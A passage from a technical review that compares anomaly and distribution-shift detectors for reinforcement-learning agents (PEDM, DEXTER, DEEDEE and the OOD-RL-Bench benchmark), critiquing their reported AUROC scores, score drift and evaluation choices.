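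The detector was tested in LunarLander, Ant, Pendulum and Cartpole, with 2,000 episodes in each: 1,000 clean, 500 with random disturbances to the actions, and 500 with physical parameters set at random. The parameter ranges were wide. For example, gravity in Pendulum and Cartpole, normally 10, could be anything from 0.1 to 50. A random draw can also land close to the normal value, which leaves the episode almost clean.

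The competing methods were PEDM, DEXTER (the window detector of Nasvytis and colleagues), DropConnect in the style of Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, and the value-uncertainty method of Sedlmeier and colleagues. The last two have no scores for disturbed actions because they were considered unsuited to that task.

| Environment and shift | New detector | PEDM | DEXTER | DropConnect | Value uncertainty |
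|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, parameters | 0.714 | 0.632 | 0.581 | 0.548 | 0.583 |
| LunarLander, actions | 0.809 | 0.663 | 0.733 | – | – |
| Ant, parameters | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.512 | 0.641 | 0.376 |
| Ant, actions | 0.768 | 0.744 | 0.829 | – | – |
| Pendulum, parameters | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.579 | 0.625 | 0.614 |
| Pendulum, actions | 0.770 | 0.712 | 0.814 | – | – |
| Cartpole, parameters | 0.737 | 0.647 | 0.633 | 0.750 | 0.669 |
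| Cartpole, actions | 0.757 | 0.733 | 0.779 | – | – |

The new detector has the highest score in only three of the eight rows. The claim that it is the best rests on averaging the two kinds of shift, which puts it first in all four environments because each rival is weaker on one kind of shift. DEXTER beats it on disturbed actions in three environments but is close to guessing on altered parameters in Ant. PEDM's scores are more even and usually slightly lower than the new detector's. The largest gain is in LunarLander, where the averages are 0.762 for the new detector, 0.657 for DEXTER and 0.648 for PEDM. In Ant it beats PEDM by 0.814 to 0.799, but the table has no standard deviations to show whether that gap would hold if the experiment were repeated.

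To test detection of unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment, Prashant and colleagues chose states they knew to be rare or unpredictable, such as very high speeds in Pendulum. The new detector scored between 0.771 and 0.936, and value uncertainty between 0.755 and 0.877. Value uncertainty scored higher in Pendulum (0.823 against 0.797) and almost the same in LunarLander. The paper's "overall" ranking averages this test with the parameter and action shifts for the new detector, but uses only the parameter and action shifts for PEDM and DEXTER, so the new detector's total is not comparable with theirs.

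The choice of comparison methods also favours the new detector. Prashant and colleagues describe the value-uncertainty method as using dropout, which Sedlmeier and colleagues had found unreliable, even though Sedlmeier and colleagues also offered a bootstrap ensemble that worked. They took DropConnect from Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, who had recommended ensembles. The score of 0.376 for value uncertainty in Ant means that uncertainty was usually lower in the altered environment than in the normal one. This result may be due more to that dropout network than to value uncertainty in general.

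## Tests with time-correlated noise, where simple statistics beat dynamics models

PEDM scores each transition separately. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that this can miss a fault whose evidence is spread over many timesteps. Their example is a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which distorts every image in much the same way. Each distortion might be small enough to pass for ordinary noise, but its persistence from one image to the next reveals the fault.

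They also argue that earlier benchmarks neglected such faults. Most injected either a constant change, such as stronger gravity, or noise drawn afresh at every timestep, which a one-step check can detect reliably. This is mostly fair, although Danesh and Fern had already raised a similar problem in 2021 with a drifting sensor whose readings also looked normal one step at a time.

### Noise that changes its pattern but not its size

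To isolate the pattern, Nasvytis and colleagues add noise from the first timestep of every episode and train the agent with it, so that noise is part of normal conditions. At onset, they change only how the noise at one timestep depends on earlier noise. An autoregressive model generates the values:

$$Y_t = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \phi_i \, Y_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $Y_t$ is the noise at timestep $t$, $\mu$ is a constant, $\phi_i$ is the weight of the noise value $i$ timesteps earlier, $p$ is the number of earlier timesteps included, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh random draw. Before onset, $\mu$ and all the weights are zero, so the noise is just the random draw. After onset, only $\phi_1$ is above zero for "1-step" noise, which depends on the previous value, and only $\phi_2$ is above zero for "2-step" noise, which depends on the value before that.

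Suppose the last two noise values were 2.0 and then −1.0, and the next three random draws are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3. With a weight of 0.95, the noise continues like this:

| Noise | Next value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1-step | −0.85 | −1.01 | −0.66 |
| 2-step | 2.00 | −1.15 | 2.20 |

The 1-step noise drifts slowly from one timestep to the next, while the 2-step noise jumps back and forth because its odd and even timesteps form two separate series.

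The correlated values in this example are also larger, because old noise carries over. With a weight of 0.95, their standard deviation would eventually be about 3.2 times that of the random draws. The experimenters have to shrink the draws by that factor after onset to keep the noise the same size. Otherwise, a detector could succeed just by registering larger noise. Nasvytis and colleagues state that the magnitude stays constant, though their formula contains no such adjustment. Their results suggest that it did stay constant, because a threefold increase would have given prediction error an AUROC of roughly 0.8 on a series of pure noise, whereas PEDM scored 0.51.

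The tests use noise in three settings. In the simplest, the agent observes a single number that is pure noise. In the observation-noise setting, the environment behaves normally but the agent receives each state with noise added. In the state-noise setting, the noise alters the state before the environment computes the next one, so it changes the environment's later states.

The last two settings use Cartpole and Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target. The observation-noise setting also uses Acrobot. The experimenters left Acrobot out of the state-noise setting because they define severity by how much the noise reduces the agent's reward, and state noise tended to increase it there. Light, medium and strong noise reduce the reward by about 1, 25 and 50 per cent. Each level has its own policy, trained with uncorrelated noise. The time-correlated noise starts at a random point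 at least five timesteps from either end of the episode.

### DEXTER and the changepoint detectors

Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER to detect such faults. It uses a software library called tsfresh to compute features of ten-timestep windows, and it has a separate isolation forest for each state coordinate. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports 794 features per coordinate, so Cartpole, with four coordinates, needs four forests and 3,176 features.

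Ten readings can't contain 794 independent pieces of information, so many of the features must overlap. Nasvytis and colleagues wanted a broad set that didn't assume any particular fault, but it includes autocorrelation coefficients, which measure how strongly a reading depends on earlier ones. The experimenters change exactly this dependence at onset, so DEXTER is well suited to this test. It may be weaker on faults that change how two coordinates vary together, because each forest receives features from only one coordinate. Nasvytis and colleagues did not test noise correlated across coordinates.

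A second version, DEXTER+C, feeds DEXTER's scores into a cumulative sum. Its threshold is set so that the sum exceeds it at any point in only 1 per cent of held-out clean episodes. Nasvytis and colleagues built PEDM+C in the same way, so that both detectors could use the history of their scores.

They also borrowed two detectors from statistics that look for a changepoint, the moment when the distribution behind a stream of data changes. OCD, by Yudong Chen, Tengyao Wang and Richard Samworth, runs likelihood-ratio tests for changes in the mean. It tests for shifts of several sizes in every coordinate and combines the evidence, so it can detect a change in one coordinate or a small change in many. A detector by Hock Peng Chan is designed for changes that affect only a fraction of the coordinates. Both assume that clean data follow a bell-shaped distribution. Each has a "patience" setting,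 the average time it should run on clean data before a false alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues set it to the average episode length.

### Where prediction error fails

The scores below for Cartpole, Acrobot and Reacher are averages over the three noise levels and both kinds of correlation.

| Setting | DEXTER | PEDM | OCD | Chan's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise, 1-step | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
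| Pure noise, 2-step | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Observation noise, Cartpole | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Observation noise, Acrobot | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Observation noise, Reacher | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| State noise, Cartpole | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| State noise, Reacher | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

DEXTER has the highest score in 30 of the 32 comparisons. With observation noise, DEXTER averages 0.83 and PEDM 0.59. With state noise, the averages are 0.70 and 0.57. On the pure noise series, DEXTER+C raises its alarm after 19.8 timesteps for 1-step noise and 28.0 for 2-step noise. PEDM+C has a detection time of 200 timesteps for both, the value given to an episode with no alarm.

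PEDM fails on pure noise because its prediction errors don't grow at onset. When clean observations are random, the best available prediction is their average, so the error depends only on the size of the noise, which stays the same. Giving the model a memory wouldn't help, because a model trained on independent noise learns that past values are useless for prediction. After onset in the 1-step case, the errors tend to keep the same sign for many timesteps in a row, which is evidence of the change, but PEDM squares the errors and so removes the sign. The result is therefore a strong objection to scoring each error by its size alone, but a weaker one to using a dynamics model at all.

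The argument of Nasvytis and colleagues is close to a proof for 2-step noise. Consecutive noise values are still independent and the same size as before, so any pair of neighbouring observations looks just as it did before onset, unless the agent has begun to behave differently. A detector that compares only neighbouring timesteps therefore has almost nothing to find. Consistent with this, PEDM scores 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50 at the three noise levels in Reacher with 2-step observation noise.

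With 1-step noise, neighbouring values do depend on each other, and here PEDM can succeed. In the same Reacher setting, it scores 0.81, 0.84 and 0.87 as the noise gets stronger, while DEXTER scores 0.67, 0.91 and 0.97, so PEDM is ahead only at the light level. Its only other win is with medium 1-step state noise in Reacher, by 0.55 to 0.51, both close to guessing. It is unclear why PEDM detects 1-step observation noise so much better in Reacher than in Cartpole or Acrobot, where it scores between 0.50 and 0.60.

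Nasvytis and colleagues also follow the unusual practice of reporting the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a detector whose scores consistently fall after onset still gets a high value. The 0.376 that Prashant and colleagues found for value uncertainty in Ant would become 0.624 under this rule. A useless detector would average slightly above 0.5, so PEDM's 0.59 and 0.57 are even weaker results than they appear. In practice, an operator needs to know beforehand whether a rise or a fall indicates a shift. PEDM's scores probably did rise in the Reacher cases it handled well, because PEDM+C responds only to increases and raised its alarm after 18 to 21 timesteps.

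The changepoint detectors do better than their assumptions would suggest. They mainly look for a change in the mean, and the mean of the noise never changes, but correlated noise can stay on one side of its mean long enough to look like a shift. When the noise is in the observations, OCD leads PEDM by 0.15 in Cartpole and 0.20 in Acrobot. Nasvytis and colleagues understate this by calling the changepoint detectors only marginally better than PEDM in these environments. In Reacher, however, both detectors usually raise an alarm within the first few timesteps, before the injected shift has begun in most episodes, probably because the arm's normal movement registers as a change in the mean.

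### Minor and severe shifts give opposite rankings

Nasvytis and colleagues then repeated tests with older shifts from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, the paper that introduced PEDM. These shifts multiply the agent's action by a constant, add noise or a fixed offset to it, change the mass of the body, or apply an outside force. Each has a minor and a severe setting.

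| Environment and shift | DEXTER, minor | DEXTER, severe | PEDM, minor | PEDM, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, action factor | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Cartpole, action noise | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Cartpole, action offset | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Cartpole, body mass | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Cartpole, force | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Reacher, action factor | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
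| Reacher, action noise | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reacher, action offset | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Reacher, body mass | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Reacher, force | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

DEXTER wins nine of the ten minor shifts, and PEDM wins nine of the ten severe ones. From the minor to the severe shifts, PEDM's average rises from 0.65 to 0.93, which makes sense because a larger fault should make its predictions worse. DEXTER's average falls from 0.74 to 0.65, and its score is lower for the severe version in nine of the ten pairs. This is strange, because a larger fault should be at least as easy to detect.

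Nasvytis and colleagues say this pattern is expected because DEXTER needs a larger window of data. This explains why PEDM is faster. On severe Cartpole shifts, PEDM+C raises its alarm within three timesteps on average, while DEXTER+C takes at least 50. But DEXTER's window is ten timesteps long for both minor and severe shifts, so the window by itself can't explain why DEXTER's AUROC falls as the shift gets larger.

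If severe shifts cut episodes short, that could explain part of the fall in DEXTER's scores. A Cartpole episode ends when the pole tips too far. If that happened 15 timesteps after onset, nine of the 15 anomalous windows would still contain clean readings, and DEXTER would struggle to tell them from clean windows. In Cartpole, DEXTER's average drops from 0.75 to 0.62 and DEXTER+C never raises an alarm for the severe force, which partly fits this explanation. But Reacher episodes can't end this way, and DEXTER's score still falls there for four of the five shifts, from 0.73 to 0.68 on average.

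Isolation forests might keep the scores from rising with severity because they place their splits between the lowest and highest values in the clean sample. A value just above that range follows the same path through a tree as one a thousand times larger, so both get the same score. This could make the scores level off, but not decline.

Printing the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC might create an apparent decline, but DEXTER+C's alarms make this unlikely. If a more severe shift raised the true AUROC from 0.24 to 0.36, for example, the printed figure would fall from 0.76 to 0.64. DEXTER+C's alarms come after 42 to 54 timesteps on the minor shifts, however, and the cumulative sum that triggers them grows only when scores are above the clean average.

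DEXTER's results for minor shifts are also suspiciously similar, ranging only from 0.71 to 0.76 over five kinds of fault in two environments, while PEDM's range from 0.59 to 0.82. The results might reflect something all these episodes share, such as score drift. If the rerun compares timesteps before and after onset in the same episode, as the noise tests do, a score that rises during the episode will look like detection. Mittag and colleagues introduced the matched-time comparison to remove that effect. In their later comparison, which used six other environments, they found no such drift in DEXTER's scores, and its AUROC rose with severity from 0.780 to 0.962. The reversal therefore probably comes from something in this rerun and not from the use of windows.

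Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors, since each does well where the other does badly. They did not test a combination. A system that raised an alarm whenever either detector did would catch more shifts, but it would also raise the false alarms of both.

### DEEDEE reduces the features to two

Aljaafari and colleagues asked how many of DEXTER's features are necessary. Their detector, DEEDEE, keeps the ten-step windows, the isolation forest for each coordinate and the averaging of scores. It replaces the 794 features with two. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest reading $x_w$ is to the earlier readings $x_i$ in a window of $w$ timesteps:

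$$k = s \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w-x_i)^2\right).$$

If all ten readings are equal, the sum is zero and the similarity has its maximum value, $s$. The similarity approaches zero as the earlier readings move away from the latest one, and the width $\sigma$ controls how quickly. Aljaafari and colleagues set $s$ to 1.5 and tune $\sigma$ on a separate set of 100 episodes. The choice of $s$ should make no difference, because multiplying every value of a feature by a constant doesn't change how an isolation forest splits the data.

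They test DEEDEE on the noise scenarios in Cartpole and Reacher, and on the older shifts in Reacher and Pusher, in which a simulated arm pushes an object. Averages of the published AUROC values look like this:

| Setting | DEEDEE | DEXTER | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise, Cartpole | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Observation noise, Reacher | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| State noise, Cartpole | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
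| State noise, Reacher | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Older shifts, Pusher, minor | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Older shifts, Pusher, severe | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Older shifts, Reacher, minor | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Older shifts, Reacher, severe | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The paper's claimed average gain of about five percentage points in accuracy over strong baselines is actually a gain in AUROC over DEXTER, and only for observation noise. For state noise, the gain is about nine points. On the older shifts, DEEDEE is almost three points behind DEXTER, and over all 44 scenarios it is about three points ahead. Most of the advantage comes from Reacher. In Cartpole, DEEDEE leads by less than two points, which is too little to mean much without error bars.

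DEEDEE beats PEDM in 11 of the 12 observation-noise tests, not all 12 as Aljaafari and colleagues say. It loses the strong 1-step test in Reacher by 0.82 to 0.87. They also count seven wins over DEXTER in these tests, but their table shows six wins and a tie. On the severe older shifts in Reacher, PEDM scores much higher than DEEDEE for everything except body mass. With action noise, for instance, PEDM scores 0.99 and DEEDEE 0.65.

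The comparison with DEXTER on the older shifts is also somewhat uncertain. Aljaafari and colleagues list DEXTER at 0.85 and 0.88 for Reacher's body-mass shifts, but its scores in the 2024 paper were 0.71 and 0.73. The same two higher figures appear for DEXTER on Pusher's body-mass shifts, so this may be a copying error. With the 2024 values, DEXTER's lead over DEEDEE on the older shifts shrinks to a little over one point. All the other detectors' scores in the noise tests are identical to those from 2024, so they probably come from the same runs. The two papers also share an author, Christian Schroeder de Witt, so DEEDEE's results are not an independent check of DEXTER's.

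Averaged over the 24 noise tests, the two features together score 0.82. The similarity alone scores 0.78, and the window mean alone, a moving average of ten readings, scores 0.76. DEXTER scores 0.75 on the same tests with its 794 features, so the moving average detects these changes in the noise about as well as DEXTER does.

Aljaafari and colleagues find this puzzling because neither feature was designed to measure dependence over time. But both respond to it indirectly. Independent noise mostly cancels out when averaged, so the mean of ten values has a standard deviation 0.32 times that of a single value. For noise of the same size with a weight of 0.95, the ratio is 0.92 for 1-step noise and 0.68 for 2-step noise. After onset, the window mean therefore strays much further from its normal range. The average sum of squared differences in the similarity feature's formula is 18 times the noise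 variance for independent noise, about 11 times for 2-step noise and about 4 times for 1-step noise. In Cartpole and Reacher, the agent's own movements obscure these differences between noise types.

This makes DEEDEE's success less surprising and suggests that the noise tests are not very demanding for a detector that uses a window. Aljaafari and colleagues call for harder benchmarks, where so few features might not be enough.

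The results for the older shifts need more caution. In seven of the ten pairs, DEEDEE's AUROC is the same to two decimal places for the minor and severe versions. Using the mean alone, DEEDEE scores 0.78 in Pusher for an action offset, a changed mass and an outside force, at both severities. A detector that responded to the faults themselves would be unlikely to produce the same score six times. It may be detecting some feature common to every test episode, or the table may contain repeated entries. Either way, these scores are weak evidence that two features are enough to detect faults in actions and dynamics.

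The claim that DEEDEE needs about 600 times less computation rests on training times. Fitting it to 45 Pusher episodes took 2.17 seconds on average, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER, 15 for OCD, 6 for Chan's detector and 4 for PEDM. DEEDEE therefore trained about 550 times faster than DEXTER, but only about 110 times faster than PEDM. The paper gives no timings for scoring, which a deployed detector has to do at every timestep, whereas training happens once. DEEDEE should still need much less computation than DEXTER to score, since it computes two features for each coordinate instead of 794.

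## Eight detectors and nine shifts in one environment

In most of the tests described so far, the experimenters included a detector they had invented. In July 2026, Mittag and colleagues released OOD-RL-Bench, which compares eight existing methods, none of them the group's own. It also controls for score drift, a flaw that may have distorted several earlier results.

Seven of the eight detectors have already come up: PEDM, ensemble disagreement, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density estimation, the cumulative sum, an autoencoder and the simple window detector, called "time-series features" in the benchmark. The eighth is a Lyapunov detector, based on an idea from the study of chaotic systems. It finds the clean stretch of trajectory most similar to the current one and measures how quickly the two move apart over the next timesteps. A fault that makes the agent's motion less stable should make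 the two trajectories separate faster.

All the results come from one agent in LunarLander. Its observation has eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, two velocities, tilt, rotation speed, and a flag for each of the two legs that shows whether it is touching the ground. The agent trained for 210,000 timesteps and earns an average reward of about 230, which counts as solving the task. Episodes last up to 500 timesteps, and every shift begins at timestep 166. Each detector is fitted on the same 30 episodes without a shift, and each of the nine shifts has 20 test episodes.

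### Five edited recordings and four live faults

Five of the shifts affect only the observations, and Mittag and colleagues edit these into recordings of normal flights:

- Noise adds a random error to every reading.
- Dropout sets readings to zero at random.
- A correlation break shuffles some coordinates' values across time, so each coordinate keeps its usual range of values but in the wrong order.
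- A regime switch moves all readings by up to two standard deviations and widens their spread.
- A delay replaces each observation with an earlier one.

The altered recording is identical to the original apart from the edit, so any difference in scores must come from the edit. But the agent never reacts to the false readings, and its reaction might have made the fault easier to detect. These five shifts therefore test whether a detector can recognise bad data without the behaviour that the data would cause.

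The other four shifts happen during the flight:

- A stuck actuator repeats one engine command.
- Dynamics scaling multiplies every change in the state by a constant of up to 2.5.
- Action-dependent dynamics does the same, but only on timesteps when the policy commands the main engine.
- Gradual drift raises the multiplier slowly over 200 timesteps.

Editing recordings would not work for these faults. Changing the engine commands in a normal recording would still show the craft landing perfectly, because its recorded positions came from the original commands. A detector could then succeed by finding a contradiction that no real fault would produce. With a live fault, each altered state affects the agent's next action, which in turn affects the next state, as in a real machine.

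### Score drift and the false-label test

A detector's scores can rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong. A lander falls, brakes and touches down, and a network may predict contact with the ground less accurately than free fall. If a score rises steadily from the first timestep to the last, every timestep after the shift's onset scores higher than every timestep before it. Comparing timesteps within the episode then gives an AUROC of 1.0, even if the injected shift had no effect.

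To measure this, Mittag and colleagues took clean episodes and falsely labelled everything from timestep 166 onward as anomalous. A detector free of drift should score about 0.5, since there is no shift to detect. The Lyapunov detector scored 0.812. PEDM, ensemble disagreement, Mahalanobis distance, the window detector and the cumulative sum all scored between 0.63 and 0.68.

Kernel density estimation's result was 0.376, which means its scores usually fell as the episode went on, possibly because a lander close to the pad and nearly at rest is in one of the most common clean states. This drift makes real shifts harder to detect, because a shift has to offset the fall before it shows up in a before-and-after comparison.

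One possible correction is to subtract the false-label AUROC from the ordinary one and add 0.5. The benchmark reports the result as a diagnostic, but the correction penalises good detectors too much. A detector that separates shifted from clean timesteps perfectly can't score above 1.0, so if its false-label AUROC is 0.67, the correction lowers its score to 0.83.

The main results instead use a matched-time comparison of the 334 scores after onset with those of the episode's clean twin at the same timesteps, so any normal rise or fall over the episode is present in both. The Lyapunov detector and PEDM looked about equally good before this correction, which lowers the Lyapunov detector's overall AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539 and PEDM's from 0.935 to 0.874.

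The matching selects which timesteps enter the comparison, so drift can no longer create a false detection. Drift can still hide a real one, because AUROC compares each anomalous score with all 334 clean scores, not just the one from the same timestep. Suppose the clean scores rise evenly from 1 to 10 after onset and a fault adds 0.5 to each of them. The anomalous score is higher at every timestep, yet the AUROC is only about 0.55.

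For live faults, the twins also match in time but not in state. If a fault delays the landing, the altered craft may still be flying after its twin has landed. A detector that scores flight higher than rest then gets credit for detecting the fault, even though flight is normal. Mittag and colleagues include such consequences on purpose because they are part of the fault's effect.

### What drift means for the older tests

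In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues ran the false-label test on fifteen detectors in six environments. Eight of the detectors showed drift, including PEDM, the cumulative sum, the window detector and the group's own new detector. Ensemble disagreement did not drift, although it had in the July test. Drift evidently depends on the environment and the agent as well as on the detector, so experimenters can't assume that one measurement applies everywhere.

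In the before-and-after comparisons of Danesh and Fern, Nasvytis and colleagues, and Aljaafari and colleagues, the anomalous timesteps always come after the normal ones, and nothing in the comparisons corrects for this. The 2021 and 2024 tests choose the onset at random, but that doesn't solve the problem because the order stays the same.

This doesn't invalidate everything those tests found. In the pure noise series of Nasvytis and colleagues, the clean data have no phases such as flight and landing, so drift is a poor explanation for DEXTER's scores of 0.89 and 0.83. Drift also can't have helped PEDM much where it scored close to 0.5. Moderate scores are more doubtful. An AUROC of 0.67 for a mild change in gravity could be a weak detection, or the detector could have scored the same on a clean episode. Small gaps between detectors are doubtful too, since one detector's scores may rise during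 an episode while another's fall.

The robot-arm test by Haider and colleagues is less exposed, because its clean and shifted groups both included early and late timesteps.

The November study also suggests how much the method of comparison can matter. In a pilot with one agent and a before-and-after comparison, Mittag and colleagues found that including the agent's actions raised their new detector's AUROC by 0.09. With ten agents and matched times, the gain was 0.010. Because they changed the number of agents and the comparison method together, drift may account for only part of the difference, but anyone relying on the pilot alone would have greatly overestimated the value of knowing the actions.

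### The overall ranking

These are the averages over the nine shifts, with matched times. Random guessing would give about 0.5 for AUROC and AUPRC, and about 0.95 for the false-positive rate.

| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | False-positive rate at 95 per cent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.378 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.847 | 0.384 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 0.743 | 0.609 |
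| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.740 | 0.642 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.717 | 0.668 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.675 | 0.743 |
| Lyapunov | 0.539 | 0.530 | 0.742 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 0.556 | 0.806 |

PEDM's lead over the window detector comes from delayed observations (0.697 against 0.533) and action-dependent dynamics (0.636 against 0.489), two shifts that PEDM itself detects poorly. Without those two, both detectors average 0.933. On AUPRC and the false-positive rate, they are almost level even with all nine shifts included. A few statistics computed over a moving window do nearly as well here as an ensemble of neural networks. PEDM also raised its alarms much later, largely because of the rule that set its threshold.

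Mahalanobis distance scores 0.981 on the regime switch and 0.889 on the stuck actuator but averages only 0.57 over the other seven shifts.

Mittag and colleagues predicted that the cumulative sum would do best on lasting changes, but it did worse than they expected. The craft starts high and ends on the ground, so even a normal landing contains long stretches far from any average, and the sum can grow in clean episodes too. Some shifts may even shrink it. Shuffling a coordinate's values across time, for example, breaks up the long stretches, and the cumulative sum scored 0.390 on that shift when the group later reran LunarLander with ten agents.

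### The best detector for each shift

| Shift | How injected | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Edited | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Dropout | Edited | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Correlation break | Edited | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Regime switch | Edited | Kernel density | 0.997 |
| Delayed observations | Edited | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Stuck actuator | Live | Kernel density | 0.919 |
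| Dynamics scaling | Live | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Live | PEDM | 0.636 |
| Gradual drift | Live | PEDM | 0.869 |

Four of the five edited shifts are practically solved. Noise, dropout and shuffling make readings jump between timesteps in a way that a real spacecraft's readings can't, and the window detector can pick up these jumps because it includes the differences between successive readings. The regime switch moves the readings to values that are rare in clean data, and a density estimate measures that rarity.

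PEDM is the best detector for three of the four live faults, where each state may look ordinary but doesn't follow from the previous state and action as it should. Its advantage over the window detector is small for dynamics scaling (0.927 versus 0.899) and larger for gradual drift (0.869 versus 0.799).

These scores depend on how large the shift is. For dynamics scaling, Mittag and colleagues also tested PEDM at several severities:

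| Severity | Multiplier on each change in state | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95 per cent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 0.695 |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 0.564 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 0.397 |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 0.287 |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 0.170 |

The score of 0.927 in the main results matches the last row, where the craft's state changes more than twice as much per timestep as it should. When the changes are only 15 per cent too large, PEDM is not much better than guessing. The published sweep covers only PEDM, so it is unclear whether another detector would do better at that severity.

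#### Why density wins on the stuck actuator

PEDM predicts the effects of actions, and a stuck engine changes those effects. But PEDM receives the action that the policy commanded, not the one that the craft executed, so its prediction is wrong only when the two differ. Whenever the policy happens to command the stuck action, the prediction is right and the score stays low.

Kernel density estimation doesn't depend on that difference. A craft that keeps repeating one command soon reaches positions, speeds and tilts that are rare in clean flights, which raises the density score. Mahalanobis distance does well for the same reason.

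Mittag and colleagues warn against concluding that density estimates can diagnose actuator faults. The score depends on where the craft ended up, and would be much the same if something other than the fault had sent it there. If a policy could compensate for the stuck engine and stay on a normal path, the density estimate would have nothing to detect. Even in this test, the threshold that catches 95 per cent of anomalous timesteps also flags 51 per cent of clean ones.

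#### Why disagreement trails prediction error

Ensemble disagreement and PEDM both use an ensemble of dynamics models, but disagreement averages 0.720 while PEDM averages 0.874. Disagreement isn't the best detector for any of the nine shifts.

This is probably because disagreement doesn't use the observed next state, so under dynamics scaling its score can stay low until the craft reaches unfamiliar states. It still detected at least one shift well, with a false-positive rate of 0.062.

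PEDM's probabilistic networks or its use of the smallest error could also account for part of the gap, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the cause.

#### Why two shifts defeat every detector

With delayed observations, a detector that scores each state separately can barely do better than chance. The delay is at most ten timesteps, so at least 324 of the 334 delayed states also appear in the clean twin's comparison group, where they get identical scores. This limits the AUROC to 0.53. Scoring a window of states instead hardly helps, because after the first few timesteps each window contains a normal piece of flight that arrives slightly late.

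The action is the only remaining sign of the shift. The recording pairs an old state with the current action, so PEDM predicts the effect of the wrong engine. But LunarLander has only four actions, so the old action will often have been the same as the current one, and PEDM's prediction is then correct. This is probably why PEDM reaches only 0.697, with a false-positive rate of 0.846.

Action-dependent dynamics is hard for a different reason, which has partly to do with the labels. The environment changes only on timesteps when the policy commands the main engine, but every timestep after onset counts as anomalous. Suppose the main engine accounts for a share $p$ of those timesteps, and a detector gives each altered transition a higher score than any clean one. If all the other timesteps look clean, they score at the level of guessing, and the result is

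$$\text{AUROC} = p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}.$$

A share of 27 per cent would give 0.636, which is PEDM's actual score. That score is therefore consistent with PEDM detecting nearly all of the altered transitions or detecting some of them badly. The AUROC can also exceed the formula's value, because an altered transition can push the craft into unusual states where later timesteps score higher.

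Knowing how often the main engine fires would help to settle this. In November, Mittag and colleagues excluded this type of shift from LunarLander because, for at least one of the agents they checked, the triggering action made up less than 20 or more than 80 per cent of clean timesteps. If the share was also below 20 per cent in July, even the perfect detector in the formula would score less than 0.60.

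### How far the ranking extends

Mittag and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of their framework, not a comprehensive study of detectors. LunarLander has eight readings and four actions. Kernel density estimation gets worse as the number of readings grows, so it might not keep its third place on a walking robot with dozens of joints. None of the tests used images.

The ranking is also based on an unweighted average over nine shifts that the experimenters chose. Five of the shifts alter observations, and the window detector is almost perfect on three of those. PEDM's lead would probably widen on a benchmark with more live faults, and it would disappear on one without delays and action-dependent dynamics.

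Finally, the benchmark uses only one trained agent. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the test episodes, so they describe how much the scores might change with 20 other flights by the same agent. They don't cover the variation from retraining the agent, which could then land differently and produce different clean data, or from refitting the detectors from new starting weights. The intervals therefore can't show whether PEDM, which leads the window detector by 0.035 in this single run, would still lead with another agent. The group's later rerun with ten agents addresses that question.

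## Fifteen detectors in six environments with ten agents each

The July ranking came from one agent in LunarLander. Four months later, Mittag and colleagues tested fifteen detectors on sixty agents, ten in each of six environments. Eight of the detectors were also in the July ranking. The other seven are DEXTER, DEXTER+C, a single dynamics model scored by its prediction error, and four of the group's own detectors, the main one being ACTI. None of the fifteen measures distances in a policy network's embedding or is an exploration bonus, so the study compares only two of the four families, dynamics models and simple statistics.

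| Environment | Numbers observed | Actions | Timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 choices | 500 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 3 choices | 500 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 continuous | 1,000 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 continuous | 1,000 |
| Humanoid | 45 | 17 continuous | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 128 | 3 choices | 1,000 |

Humanoid is a simulated two-legged robot. Breakout is a miniature version of the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. A fixed random matrix reduces the game's last four frames, which contain 1,600 on-or-off pixels, to 128 numbers. Every detector receives those numbers instead of the raw images.

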